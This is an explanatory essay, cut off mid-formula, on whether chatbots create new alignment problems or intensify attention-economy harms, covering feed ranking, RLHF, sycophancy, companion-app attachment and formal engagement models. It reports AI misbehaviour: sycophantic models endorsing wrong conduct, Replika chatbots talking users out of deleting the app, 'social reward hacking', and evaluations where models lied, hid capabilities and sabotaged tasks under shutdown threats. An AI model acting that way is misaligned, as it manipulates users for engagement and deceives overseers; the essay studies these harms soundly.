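# Do large language models create new alignment problems or intensify the harms of the attention economy?

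## Attention markets, persuasive technology and language models

The attention economy is the group of markets in which firms compete for human attention, a scarce good that they often resell to advertisers. Newspapers and broadcasters worked this way long before the internet. Since about 2010, social media companies have used machine learning to pick the posts and videos most likely to hold each user's attention. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) reached the same public in late 2022. An LLM learns from large amounts of text and generates new text in response to a prompt, so a chatbot writes something for each user instead of selecting from what other people have made, as a social media feed does.

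By then researchers had spent years studying the harms of engagement optimisation, which means choosing or training a system to increase measured behaviour such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Some of them treated it as a problem of alignment, the match between what developers optimise an AI system to do and what its users, or society, would endorse on reflection. People disagree about how much of this work applies to chatbots, which may create problems that feeds never had, intensify the existing competition for attention, or ease it somewhat. Much of the disagreement depends on how feeds and chatbots work.

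### Attention as a scarce good

The economist Herbert Simon made the founding argument in a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, long extracts of which appear in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce. "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", so people have to decide how to allocate the attention available. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on readers rather than publishers. When Simon suggested that friends calculate what the New York Times cost them, including their reading time, the result usually alarmed them but did not lead them to cancel their subscriptions.

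Simon was writing about managers and their computers, not advertising. His rule for designers was that an information system reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A business funded by advertising has a reason to do the opposite. Information on the web is hard to charge for, because anyone can read it and one reader does not use it up. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) describes embedded advertising as part of an implicit "attentional bargain" that gets around this difficulty. The reader gets the article free and takes in the advertisement with it, and the advertiser pays the publisher. The publisher is then selling the reader's attention, and can earn more by holding it for longer.

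Advertising only partly explains the focus on engagement. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* reports on a 2020 workshop about recommender systems, the software that picks and orders existing items for each user, as in a social media feed. According to the report, engagement dominated recommendation even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. A product fails if people stop using it, however it is funded, so subscription businesses also have reason to track engagement.

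### Persuasive technology and habit-forming design

Researchers in a separate line of work studied how machines change what people do. In *Persuasive Computers* (1998), B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford, defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviours. He held that persuasion requires an intention and that machines have none, so a persuasive machine gets its intention from people. This may come from the designer, from someone who gives the device to another person (a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser, hoping he will become tidier), or from the user (someone who buys a calorie counter to eat less).

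Fogg also distinguished three ways a computer can persuade. As a tool, it makes a behaviour easier. As a medium, it offers an experience, such as a simulation of the consequences of unsafe sex. As a social actor, it speaks, plays a role such as coach or pet, or follows social rules such as greeting and taking turns. Fogg's example of a social actor was a children's CD-ROM in which a cartoon character urged children to eat vegetables and praised them when they did.

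Experiments supported the idea of the computer as a social actor. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere flattery or neutral feedback. Flattered participants felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than those who got neutral feedback, even though they knew the flattery was unrelated to their performance. Sincere praise had about the same effect. The sample is small, and because no human flatterer took part, the claim that computer flattery works like human flattery relies on earlier psychology. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had already helped them than to a different one. In his later book *Persuasive Technology*, Fogg attributes such reactions to instinct but acknowledges that no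 study had shown exactly how they arise.

Designers of consumer software took up a more practical strand of this research. In Fogg's model of behaviour, as MIT Technology Review summarises it, people act when a trigger coincides with enough motivation and enough ability. Motivation is hard to change, so designers do better to make the action easier. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found in training animals that a varying reward, sometimes very desirable and sometimes nothing, makes a behaviour more frequent and more likely to continue after the rewards stop. Slot machines are the classic example of this in humans. Nir Eyal's *The Hooked Model* turned these ideas into a four-phase method for companies: a trigger, an action, a variable reward, and an investment by the user that makes the product more valuable to them later.

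Common features of phone apps fit the recipe closely. A notification is the trigger, and an endless feed reduces the action to a swipe. The reward varies because the next post may be dull or delightful, and the user's accumulated follows and posts are the investment. In February 2026 the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender as addictive features of TikTok (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Fogg had anticipated some of this in the 1998 paper, which lists a computerised slot machine among its ethically doubtful cases because makers and casinos gain while players lose money and time.

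### How an engagement-ranked feed works

Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), argues that companies apply psychological expertise to the interface, while the ranking comes almost entirely from patterns in records of behaviour. The software essentially ranks posts for a user according to how similar users engaged with similar posts.

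X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its feed makes a convenient example. When a user opens the app, the software first gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the number at some 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this user is to take each of a list of actions. The list that X (2026) gives for its current system has fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking the author and reporting the post. The company sets a weight for every action, positive for a like and negative for a block. The software multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

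score = (weight of like × probability of like) + (weight of reply × probability of reply) + …

It then sorts the posts by score, holds back repeated posts by one author, removes what the rules forbid and mixes in advertisements.

The predictions are a forecast, but the weights are a decision, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out. In the 2023 code a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Two invented posts show how much hangs on this, if the weights for likes and retweets stay where they were:

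| | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Post B | 2% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.147 | 0.062 |

The feed puts post B first under the older weight, even though five times as many people would like post A. The newer weight reverses the order, although no user's behaviour has changed.

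Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Early recommenders asked people for ratings, but too few people gave them, Partnership on AI explains, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. This led to clickbait, because what people click differs from what they value. Companies have since changed proxies more than once. According to Narayanan, YouTube moved from click rates to expected watch time in 2012 because of clickbait, and Facebook in 2018 adopted a measure of "meaningful social interactions" that weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. Facebook later realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, and divisive posts reliably attract comments.

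User behaviour provides the data used to train the prediction model and the history from which the model predicts. It also determines which changes the company keeps, because companies evaluate changes with A/B tests, live experiments that randomly give each user one of two versions. Most A/B tests are short, but in a rare long one, Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement at first and lowered it over a year.

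### How a chatbot is trained

In pre-training, the first stage of a chatbot's training, developers repeatedly adjust a model so that it better predicts the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of human writing and can plausibly continue almost any text. Nothing in this stage measures whether a reader was pleased or came back.

A good continuation is not always a good answer, so developers next train the model on examples of helpful dialogue and then on human judgements. In the basic procedure a person reads a prompt with two possible responses and picks the better one. Many thousands of such choices go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which response people will prefer. It gives every response a number. The developers fit the numbers so that the gap between two of them matches the odds of the choice:

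probability that people prefer response A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two responses have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to choose either, and if A scores one point higher, about 73% of judges would choose it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started, because training too hard for high scores produces odd text that scores well but reads badly. Developers now also use judgements by other models and automatic checks, such as whether a program runs, so human approval is only part of what shapes a current system.

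User behaviour influences a language model in fewer ways than it influences a feed. The people who rate responses for training may be paid contractors who never use the product, and they usually assess single responses, not weeks of use. A company can narrow the difference by training on users' thumbs-up ratings or by keeping whichever version brings people back more often in an A/B test. Even without retraining, the user's own words shape each reply, and with a memory feature so do words from months ago.

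A known weakness of this training is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose that judges choosing between two equally accurate responses pick the more agreeable one 60% of the time. The reward model will then score the more agreeable response about 0.4 points higher, and RLHF will push the model towards agreeableness on every prompt. A slight preference among the judges can therefore become consistent behaviour in the model, even if nobody intends it.

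One way to measure sycophancy is to compare models' responses with judgments people have already made. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study that used Reddit posts in which most human responders thought the poster was in the wrong. One poster had left trash in a park that had no trash cans. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of these cases. Reddit users are imperfect judges of conduct, but they are a fair comparison because they have no particular reason to please the person asking.

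### Three positions

Some argue that language models create new kinds of problems. Unlike a feed, which can only show what somebody has already made, a chatbot can answer an objection, remember what a person has confided and adjust its tone to them. People also consult chatbots about matters they would once have taken to a friend or a doctor. Those who hold this view expect the worst effects to come from trust and attachment, which screen-time measures would largely miss. They also worry that institutions will come to rely on the same few models for advice and judgement.

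A second camp thinks language models intensify an existing problem. Companies again optimise a proxy for what people want, under the same commercial pressure, and some of them run both social media feeds and chatbots. The technologies are also merging. X now ranks its feed with a model adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that Meta is working on a similar merger for Facebook, Instagram and its advertising. X's ranking model is not a chatbot and only predicts likes and replies, so it shows that LLM technology can serve the feeds' old objective, but not whether chatbots have the same objective.

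The more hopeful position is that language models relieve the pressures of the attention economy. Wojtowicz and colleagues formalize this position by defining "pull" as the value a platform delivers to the person paying attention and "push" as the value it delivers to others who want to steer that attention, each as a share of what the platform could deliver with what it knows about the person. Older platforms can reorder web pages but cannot separate their contents, so the reader gets the advertisement along with the article. A generative model can extract the one paragraph a reader needs and leave out the advertisement. But Wojtowicz and colleagues also warn that a system that understands a person's wishes better can target that person better, and that removing the advertising removes the money that paid for the article.

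Simon's rule for designers is a useful test of the hopeful position. A chatbot that summarizes ten pages in a paragraph passes, because it takes in more than it gives out. The same chatbot fails when it drafts ten emails from a one-line request, which gives the recipients more to read. Each position could therefore be right about some products and wrong about others, and a companion app (a chatbot sold for friendship, romance or emotional support) is a very different case from a search assistant.

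### Four comparisons

The problems posed by language models and the attention economy may be the same in some respects and different in others, so distinguishing the positions requires comparing the objective, the mechanism of influence, the harm and the remedy separately.

A feed ranks content by a weighted sum of predicted user actions, while a reward model scores answers by predicted human preference. Both measures are proxies, and formal models of misaligned engagement apply to either one if it rewards something people would not endorse. But a considered choice between two answers is different evidence from a reflexive swipe. The comparison therefore depends on which signals companies use to train and select their models. Those choices depend partly on what earns the companies money, including the advertising that some chatbots now carry.

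The mechanism is harder to compare. Feeds select content, whereas language models compose it, but people responded socially to flattering software in the 1990s, so that response is not new. Fogg warned that finding one program more persuasive than one video is little evidence about programs and videos in general, because too many things differ at once. He advised changing one aspect of a technology at a time. By that standard, an experiment that varies only how agreeable a chatbot is, or whether it remembers the user, is more informative than one that compares a chatbot with a feed. Fogg's own definition is also hard to apply to language models, since a model can flatter people without any designer having intended it. Feeds had already raised that difficulty when engagement weights favoured outrage that nobody at Facebook had asked for.

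The difference between kind and degree matters most when comparing harms. Critics blame feeds for lost time, compulsive use, misinformation and political division, and Narayanan adds that feeds weaken institutions such as journalism and science by rewarding work for reasons unrelated to those institutions' standards. Some reported harms of chatbots look similar. Others affect a person's judgement more directly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Harms to society from feeds or chatbots are difficult to detect because an A/B test compares two groups of users, and a damaged institution affects both.

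Perhaps the most practical test is whether regulators can reuse the remedies that work on feeds. Some have no obvious counterpart in a chatbot, which has no list to rearrange or put in chronological order, but notifications and autoplay can be switched off in any product. Publishing code helps less as language models take over more of a system's work. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points at which X's live system depends on something missing from the published code, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

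One proposed remedy has in a sense already been tried. A 2020 Partnership on AI workshop recommended that platforms rely less on clicks, pay a panel of people for considered feedback, and perhaps use reinforcement learning to find out what would make that feedback more favourable. This is very close to RLHF, which chatbot developers adopted for their own reasons, and sycophancy appeared anyway. Considered feedback may still be a better guide than clicks, but people can evidently approve of answers that do not serve them well, even after brief reflection.

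## The arguments for continuity and for novelty

### Were recommender systems an alignment problem?

In 2019, more than three years before chatbots reached a wide public, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon treated social media feeds as an AI alignment problem. Their Effective Altruism Forum post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, argued that companies were applying one of the most powerful optimisation processes in the world to clicks, time spent and daily users. These metrics are only weakly correlated with what users care about. An aligned recommender would favour what people would choose if they had more information and more time to think.

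Vendrov and Nixon also expected work on aligning recommender systems to help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Feeds had billions of users, so researchers could test ideas on them and learn quickly. Both problems involve learning what people want from ordinary language, making good use of scarce human feedback and withstanding deliberate manipulation. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI alignment problem, though Vendrov had very low confidence that the post's numbers meant anything.

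Rohin Shah, a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, wrote on the Alignment Forum that the evidence of harm from recommender systems was poor and that many of the supposed problems seemed to be older than the systems. Shah also argued that the "core feature of AI alignment" is that the system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and "creates plans in new situations that you ...", and thought recommenders did neither.

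In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their post agreeing that the evidence for concrete harms was weak, but they did not accept the conceptual objection. One of them replied in the comments that some recommenders trained with reinforcement learning could already produce and carry out new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. Shah asked how anyone knew that, and thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before.

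By Shah's criterion, today's AI agents raise alignment problems, while a feed that scores posts one at a time and sorts them does not. An agent has to plan because no developer can foresee every website or file it will encounter. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes tests in which advanced models lied, hid capabilities and sabotaged tasks. Researchers staged the conditions by giving the models a goal and then introducing competing instructions or threats of shutdown, but the behaviour was clearly the sort Shah had in mind.

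A chatbot's flattery is harder to classify. The model can reply to a quarrel that nobody has described to it before, and it may plan when it works on a long programming task, but it needs no plan to take the user's side. It produces agreeable replies because training made them more likely, which is close to Shah's picture of a system that repeats what has worked. Much of what people complain about in chatbots therefore does not depend on the abilities that, for Shah, made alignment a distinct problem. Those abilities would matter more if a model worked out that a lonely user talks for longer after falling out with a friend, and acted on it.

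Shah's example of how a reformed recommender could fail also applies to chatbots. Suppose a company did as Vendrov and Nixon wished, collected thousands of considered judgments from users, fitted a reward model to them and trained its recommender on the scores. With too few examples, the reward model might learn that encouraging people to do what they want is always good, and the recommender might then promote posts that encourage suicide to people who are considering it. Chatbot developers now use much the same procedure. The failure would have the same cause in either product and would not require planning by the system.

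### The case for continuity

The argument that chatbots continue the old problem runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies tune both feeds and chatbots to people's short-term responses.
2. Short-term responses differ systematically from what is good for people over months and years.
3. The harder a company tunes a system to a faulty measure, the further the system drifts from what people need.
4. Chatbots will therefore harm people for the same reason that feeds do.

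Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes this argument mainly about feeds. Companies optimise algorithms to predict observable behaviour, and Lerman uses "functional misalignment" to mean a systematic mismatch between that objective and the human goals the predictions are supposed to serve. The algorithms are working as designed. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgments, so an algorithm that learns from behaviour mostly learns the reactions. The content it then shows people influences their behaviour, which becomes new training data. Across millions of users, small early differences grow into large ones, and material that provokes anger or envy spreads.

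If Lerman is right, some popular remedies will fail. Collecting more clicks, or predicting them more accurately, only makes a company better at catering to the same reactions. Publishing the ranking criteria does not help much either, because people still respond to a feed even when they understand how it influences them. Lerman concludes that governments need to limit the optimisation itself.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make the equivalent argument about chatbots in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean a focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. Their main example is RLHF, because the people who rate responses judge them one at a time. Newer methods that train a model on written principles mostly have the same limitation, since they also assess isolated outputs.

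Denton and colleagues describe harms of this kind in four areas of well-being. Handing work to a chatbot saves effort, but in a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A companion chatbot relieves loneliness but may leave its user with less patience for the friction of human relationships. Reassurance calms people in the moment, yet those who rely on it may become less resilient. A chatbot also offers a safe place to try out an identity, but someone who consults it about everything may stop trusting their own intuition. In each case, a rater comparing two responses can see the benefit but not the harm.

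Recommender systems also show why replacing short-term metrics with long-term ones may not protect users. When platforms realised that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, they began to optimise for "long-term value", but most of them measured it by retention and continued engagement, so a user who wanted to stop and could not still counted as a success. A chatbot company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with monthly return visits would make the same mistake.

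The two papers describe different gaps, though. Lerman's is between reflex and reflection, whereas Denton and colleagues are mostly concerned with the gap between immediate and later effects. A person who carefully compares two answers is reflecting at least somewhat, so Lerman's explanation fits RLHF less well than it fits a feed. But that person still cannot foresee how a thousand such answers will affect them. Chatbots trained on considered ratings could therefore largely avoid the feeds' reliance on reflex while still failing to account for long-term effects.

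Lerman's account of collective harm applies poorly to chatbots. In the MusicLab experiment, one of the clearest illustrations, participants rated songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. A few songs came to dominate, different songs won in otherwise identical settings, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. These effects require a shared chart. A chatbot's reply to one person does not appear on the next person's screen, so it cannot gain popularity in this way. Its collective effects are more likely to come from many people consulting the same model. Denton and colleagues mention converging ideas and a shrinking stock of shared knowledge, which overlap with arguments about "gradual disempowerment" (people losing influence as institutions come to rely on AI) and "full-stack alignment" (aligning those institutions together with their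 AI systems).

It is also uncertain how much the gap must widen as companies optimise harder. Lerman cites large field experiments in which platforms could reduce polarisation modestly without losing much engagement. If that result holds up, companies could improve their feeds somewhat, and perhaps make chatbots less flattering, with little loss of engagement.

More seriously, the argument does not establish how much harm to expect. Restaurants, newspapers and teachers whose students grade them all depend on short-term approval, and many serve people reasonably well. In a related complaint under Vendrov and Nixon's post, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender was aligned. The engineer argued that users surely preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones, and that Netflix earned its money from subscriptions rather than viewing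 time, so its recommender was misaligned only if people were spending their money against their own wishes. Another reader replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which made them spend more time on the site than they wanted.

That reply shows that a gap can exist but doesn't show that it is large. Denton and colleagues accept that nobody has a good measure for chatbots either, because studies that follow users for months are hard to scale and changes in someone's life are hard to trace to a particular behaviour of a model. They also warn that training a model to put people's welfare above their wishes risks paternalism, since cultures disagree about what welfare is. The continuity argument plausibly explains why chatbots might do harm, but it gives little indication of how often they do.

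### The attachment economy

The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that spent years warning about the attention economy, thinks a different market is now emerging. Its newsletter *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) describes the older market as a trade in people's focus and the newer one as a trade in their capacity to bond. The idea owes much to the researcher Zak Stein, whose reasoning the Center sets out in *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*:

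1. Feeds exploit attention, which determines what a person focuses on.
2. Companion chatbots exploit attachment, the system by which infants bond with their caregivers and which becomes a template for later relationships.
3. Interfering with attachment alters a person's identity and ability to trust others, so the harm goes deeper than lost time.
4. Companion chatbots are therefore a new kind of problem and need new remedies.

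Stein is less worried by the delusions that make headlines than by what he calls subclinical attachment disorders, in which people come to prefer intimacy with machines. To the obvious objection that children have always been attached to teddy bears, Stein replies that a teddy bear never tries to convince a child that it is real, and that it helps the child learn to do without a parent's comfort for a while. A healthy child who has to choose picks the mother over the bear. A companion chatbot simulates affection in return, and Stein thinks it takes over the soothing that adults should have learned to do for themselves.

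His advice to families follows from this distinction. He thinks someone hooked on a feed is like a person with a drug habit and may benefit from a break. Because he sees someone attached to a chatbot as more like a person in an abusive relationship, he advises relatives to stay in contact, avoid ultimatums, gradually point out how the product manipulates its user, and expect grief. This is perhaps the most testable part of the theory, because it implies that abrupt withdrawal should work less well for companion apps than for social media.

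The evidence for the rest is thin. Stein has analysed dozens of cases, but they all involve people who had already come to harm, so they cannot show how common the problem is or what would have happened without a chatbot. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, report that loneliness and poor human relationships often precede strong attachment to AI, so some of the causation may run the other way. Stein also proposes that spending hours trying to read the mind of something that has none can disturb the brain's "mirror neurons" and bring on states like psychosis. According to Kirk and colleagues, the evidence that mirror neurons exist to help people understand one another is mixed, so they are a weak basis for a theory of psychosis.

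The word "economy" also implies that commercial exploitation produces the attachment. The history of chatbots suggests that attachment can form without it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. His secretary had watched him build it and knew it was a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Wanting privacy is not the same as lasting attachment, but she responded this way to a program that nobody had tuned to keep her using it.

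Shah had raised a similar problem with the campaign against the attention economy. A podcast interviewer told Tristan Harris, the Center's co-founder, that WhatsApp had bad outcomes despite having neither advertisements nor a recommender, which suggested that these might not be the cause. By Shah's account, Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, as though that supported his case. Companies may well make attachment stronger or more common, but showing this requires a comparison with chatbots that no company has tuned to encourage attachment.

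Other writers draw the economic boundary elsewhere. Bozdağ (2025), in *The AI-mediated intimacy economy*, defines an intimacy economy as a market in which people exchange personal and emotional data for experiences that cater to their emotional and psychological needs. This is a familiar bargain, in which users hand over data and get a personalised service, although Bozdağ calls it a paradigm shift. The data are more private than before, but some of the proposed remedies (consent that takes account of context, transparency, and legal recognition of emotional data as intellectual property) would extend existing ideas about data protection and ownership. Chaudhary and Penn's "intention economy", which *The Hammer Shapes the Mind* (2025) describes as a market in people's intentions, is more closely tied to advertising.

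Attachment to a chatbot could also be new even if the business around it stays the same. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that companion apps promise intimacy but are structured in a way that makes a genuinely reciprocal relationship impossible, and that they reproduce the exploitative hierarchies of earlier platforms. On this view, a company can use attention or attachment to obtain the other, so it is a mistake to ask which is the real commodity.

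### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk and colleagues are more cautious than Stein. They begin by asking why people are inclined to form personal relationships with AI systems. Drawing on the research tradition to which Fogg and Nass contributed, they suggest that people treat a machine as a social agent when, like a chatbot, it gives social cues such as greetings or jokes and seems to be a source of communication rather than a channel for other people's messages. Frequent use is not enough to produce a relationship, since people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones and treat them as a means of reaching others. Detailed knowledge of the user is not enough either, since recommenders have plenty and most people feel no deep relationship with them.

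A series of interactions is likely to feel like a relationship when each party's behaviour affects the other, when the partner seems irreplaceable, and when each meeting builds on the last. Early chatbots started afresh with every conversation. Memory and personalisation now provide much of the missing continuity, and users have another reason to depend on an assistant that also carries out tasks.

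This matters for alignment because the usual methods assume that people's preferences are fixed before the AI system arrives. The developer's job is then to find out what people want and to correct the system when it falls short. But close relationships change what people want and how they judge. If a chatbot is in such a relationship, it influences both its developers' goal and the feedback they use to judge whether they have met it. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" for the task of aligning an AI system while accounting for this mutual influence.

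A novelist might show drafts to a chatbot and at first value blunt criticism. After a year of gentle encouragement from the chatbot, the novelist might come to dislike criticism and give encouraging replies the highest ratings. The ratings would be sincere and higher than before, but the chatbot would be no better at what the novelist originally wanted. Whether it had become better aligned would depend on whether the novelist's old or new wishes should count.

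Kirk and colleagues call the harmful version "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well by a route that the designers did not intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. A chatbot would be social reward hacking if it used emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions, and so got longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Examples include sycophancy and the attempts of some chatbots on the companion app Replika to talk users out of deleting the app.

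Kirk and colleagues claim less novelty for their theory than its vocabulary suggests. They say that feedback loops between technology and preferences are not new, and that recommenders have long influenced what people want. They expect the influence to be stronger when people are attached to a system, feel indebted to it or want to please it. This seems likely because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, but that finding comes from studies of human advisers. Much of the research on people and computers consists of single sessions, which cannot show how a relationship affects people over a year.

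The dilemmas they draw from the theory are also partly familiar. A person who watches one more video at midnight already faces a conflict between present and future selves, and recommenders had already raised the question of whose preferences a person ends up with. The conflict between companionship with an AI system and companionship with people is the hardest to find in a feed, because feeds took time away from friends but few people regarded a feed as a friend.

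### A new mechanism or a stronger old one?

According to the Center for Humane Technology, no earlier technology could target people's capacity for bonding in the way that chatbots do. People also formed bonds through older media, so the claim depends on what is new about how chatbots target this capacity. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the bonds that audiences form with television performers, which they called parasocial. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) recounts that they distinguished a viewer's sense of contact during a programme from the relationship that lasts between programmes. Viewers experienced the intimacy as genuine although the performer did not know they existed. Fogg's later account of computers as social actors covered praise, role-play and turn-taking in software. By the late 1990s, researchers had therefore described both lasting one-sided bonds and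 social responses to machines.

Several recent writers think the parasocial model does not fit chatbots. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites Liu's (2025) warning that chatbots are more reciprocal and adaptive than anything Horton and Wohl had in mind. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), the main difference is that AI agents can "talk back". *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of people who role-play with characters on the companion platform Character.AI, suggests that an illusion of reciprocity may make these relationships more potent than one-way ones. Some users reported missing real-life engagements to spend more time on the site. Without a comparison group of devoted television fans, though, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the characters' replies.

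Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reciprocal", which can mean that the other party responds or that the other party cares. A television presenter does neither for an individual viewer. A chatbot responds, but Kirk and colleagues hold that current systems are not conscious or emotionally driven as people in relationships are. They also think this makes little difference to the effect on users, which depends mainly on whether users perceive a relationship. If they are right, attachment to a chatbot is still one-sided in the sense that mattered most to Horton and Wohl, and the human tendency behind it is old.

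In the older cases, one person's bond could not influence the presenter, program or character they were attached to. A presenter could adjust to ratings but not to one viewer's mood that evening. ELIZA answered individuals by fixed rules, and the cartoon character in Fogg's example praised every child from a script. A modern companion app can respond to a particular person, remember that person for months and, if the company trains on users' behaviour, change according to what keeps such people talking. Feeds already adapted to individuals in this way, but not in the role of a friend. The combination is new even if no single ingredient is. Experiments that change one ingredient at a time, as Fogg advised, could settle whether the combination produces a different kind of attachment or just more of the same.

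People have long exploited attachment through personal interaction. Kirk and colleagues cite City of London Police figures showing losses of £94.7 million to romance fraud in a year. Like a companion app, a fraudster adapts each message to the recipient, but the fraudster has to plan the deception and can write to only a limited number of people. A company can offer a companion to millions at once, and if training favours long conversations, the product may learn, without anyone intending it, to discourage people from leaving. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying in this unintended form, since people can at least recognise and guard against a swindler.

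## Formal models of optimising for engagement

Several researchers have worked out mathematically how a product can harm its users even if nobody at the company intends it. Most of their models describe feeds, though some later ones extend to chatbots. To write one, a researcher has to state exactly what people want, what the company can observe and what the software can produce.

### A well-meaning platform that sees only behaviour

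*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. Economists call the host's inference "revealed preference", and designers of recommender systems rely on it whenever they treat a longer visit as a better one.

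Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if the item appeals to it, moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when the impulsive self loses interest. The reflective self's judgement defines the user's welfare. The platform's sole aim is to maximise that welfare, but it can observe only how long users stay.

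Four numbers describe a visit. Each item is worth v to the reflective self for as long as that self wants more, and the same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each item there is a chance q that the reflective self still wants to continue. Finally, p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". The user gains v − W from each item until the reflective self has had enough, and after that loses W on each further item that impulse adds. On average:

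session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both quantities are zero. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
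| Much more moreish | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

Two of the changes lengthen the average session from two items to three. One raises welfare by half and the other lowers it by a quarter, but a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions grow to six items, and a visit is then worth nothing to the user. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit, although the platform's figures would have looked excellent until then. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then abruptly delete their accounts.

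Engagement can also rise while welfare falls even when users aren't impulsive, if content holds them for longer but gives them less per item. Someone who wants to pair earphones with a phone is best served by one short video, but a series of mediocre ones will keep them watching longer. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five exchanges would also hold them for longer and serve them less well.

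In the model, a platform that maximises engagement also comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Kleinberg and colleagues liken such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

The model makes two important assumptions. The first is that the reflective self is always right about what is good for the user, which someone who enjoys an evening of silly videos might dispute. The second is that the reflective self correctly predicts how much time the user will spend on impulse, so nobody keeps visiting when it leaves them worse off. Real people who misjudge this could do worse than the model allows.

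### What it costs a user to push back

Besides staying or leaving, users who know that a feed responds to their behaviour can skip tempting items to get fewer of them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile.

In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive self determines for how long. For example, a person may play calm music while working but also like a singer whose songs are distracting. Other users of the service really want to hear the singer. The algorithm estimates which kind of person each listener is from what they accept and refuse, and recommends whatever should produce the most engagement.

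Suppose the singer's songs hold this listener for ten minutes at a time and calm music for five. The listener must then accept fewer than half of the singer's songs, or the singer remains the more profitable recommendation. If the singer's fans dominate the algorithm's expectations, the listener has to refuse every one. Each refusal means giving up something the listener would have enjoyed a little, so it pays only for a person whose planning horizon, in recommendations, is longer than:

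value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

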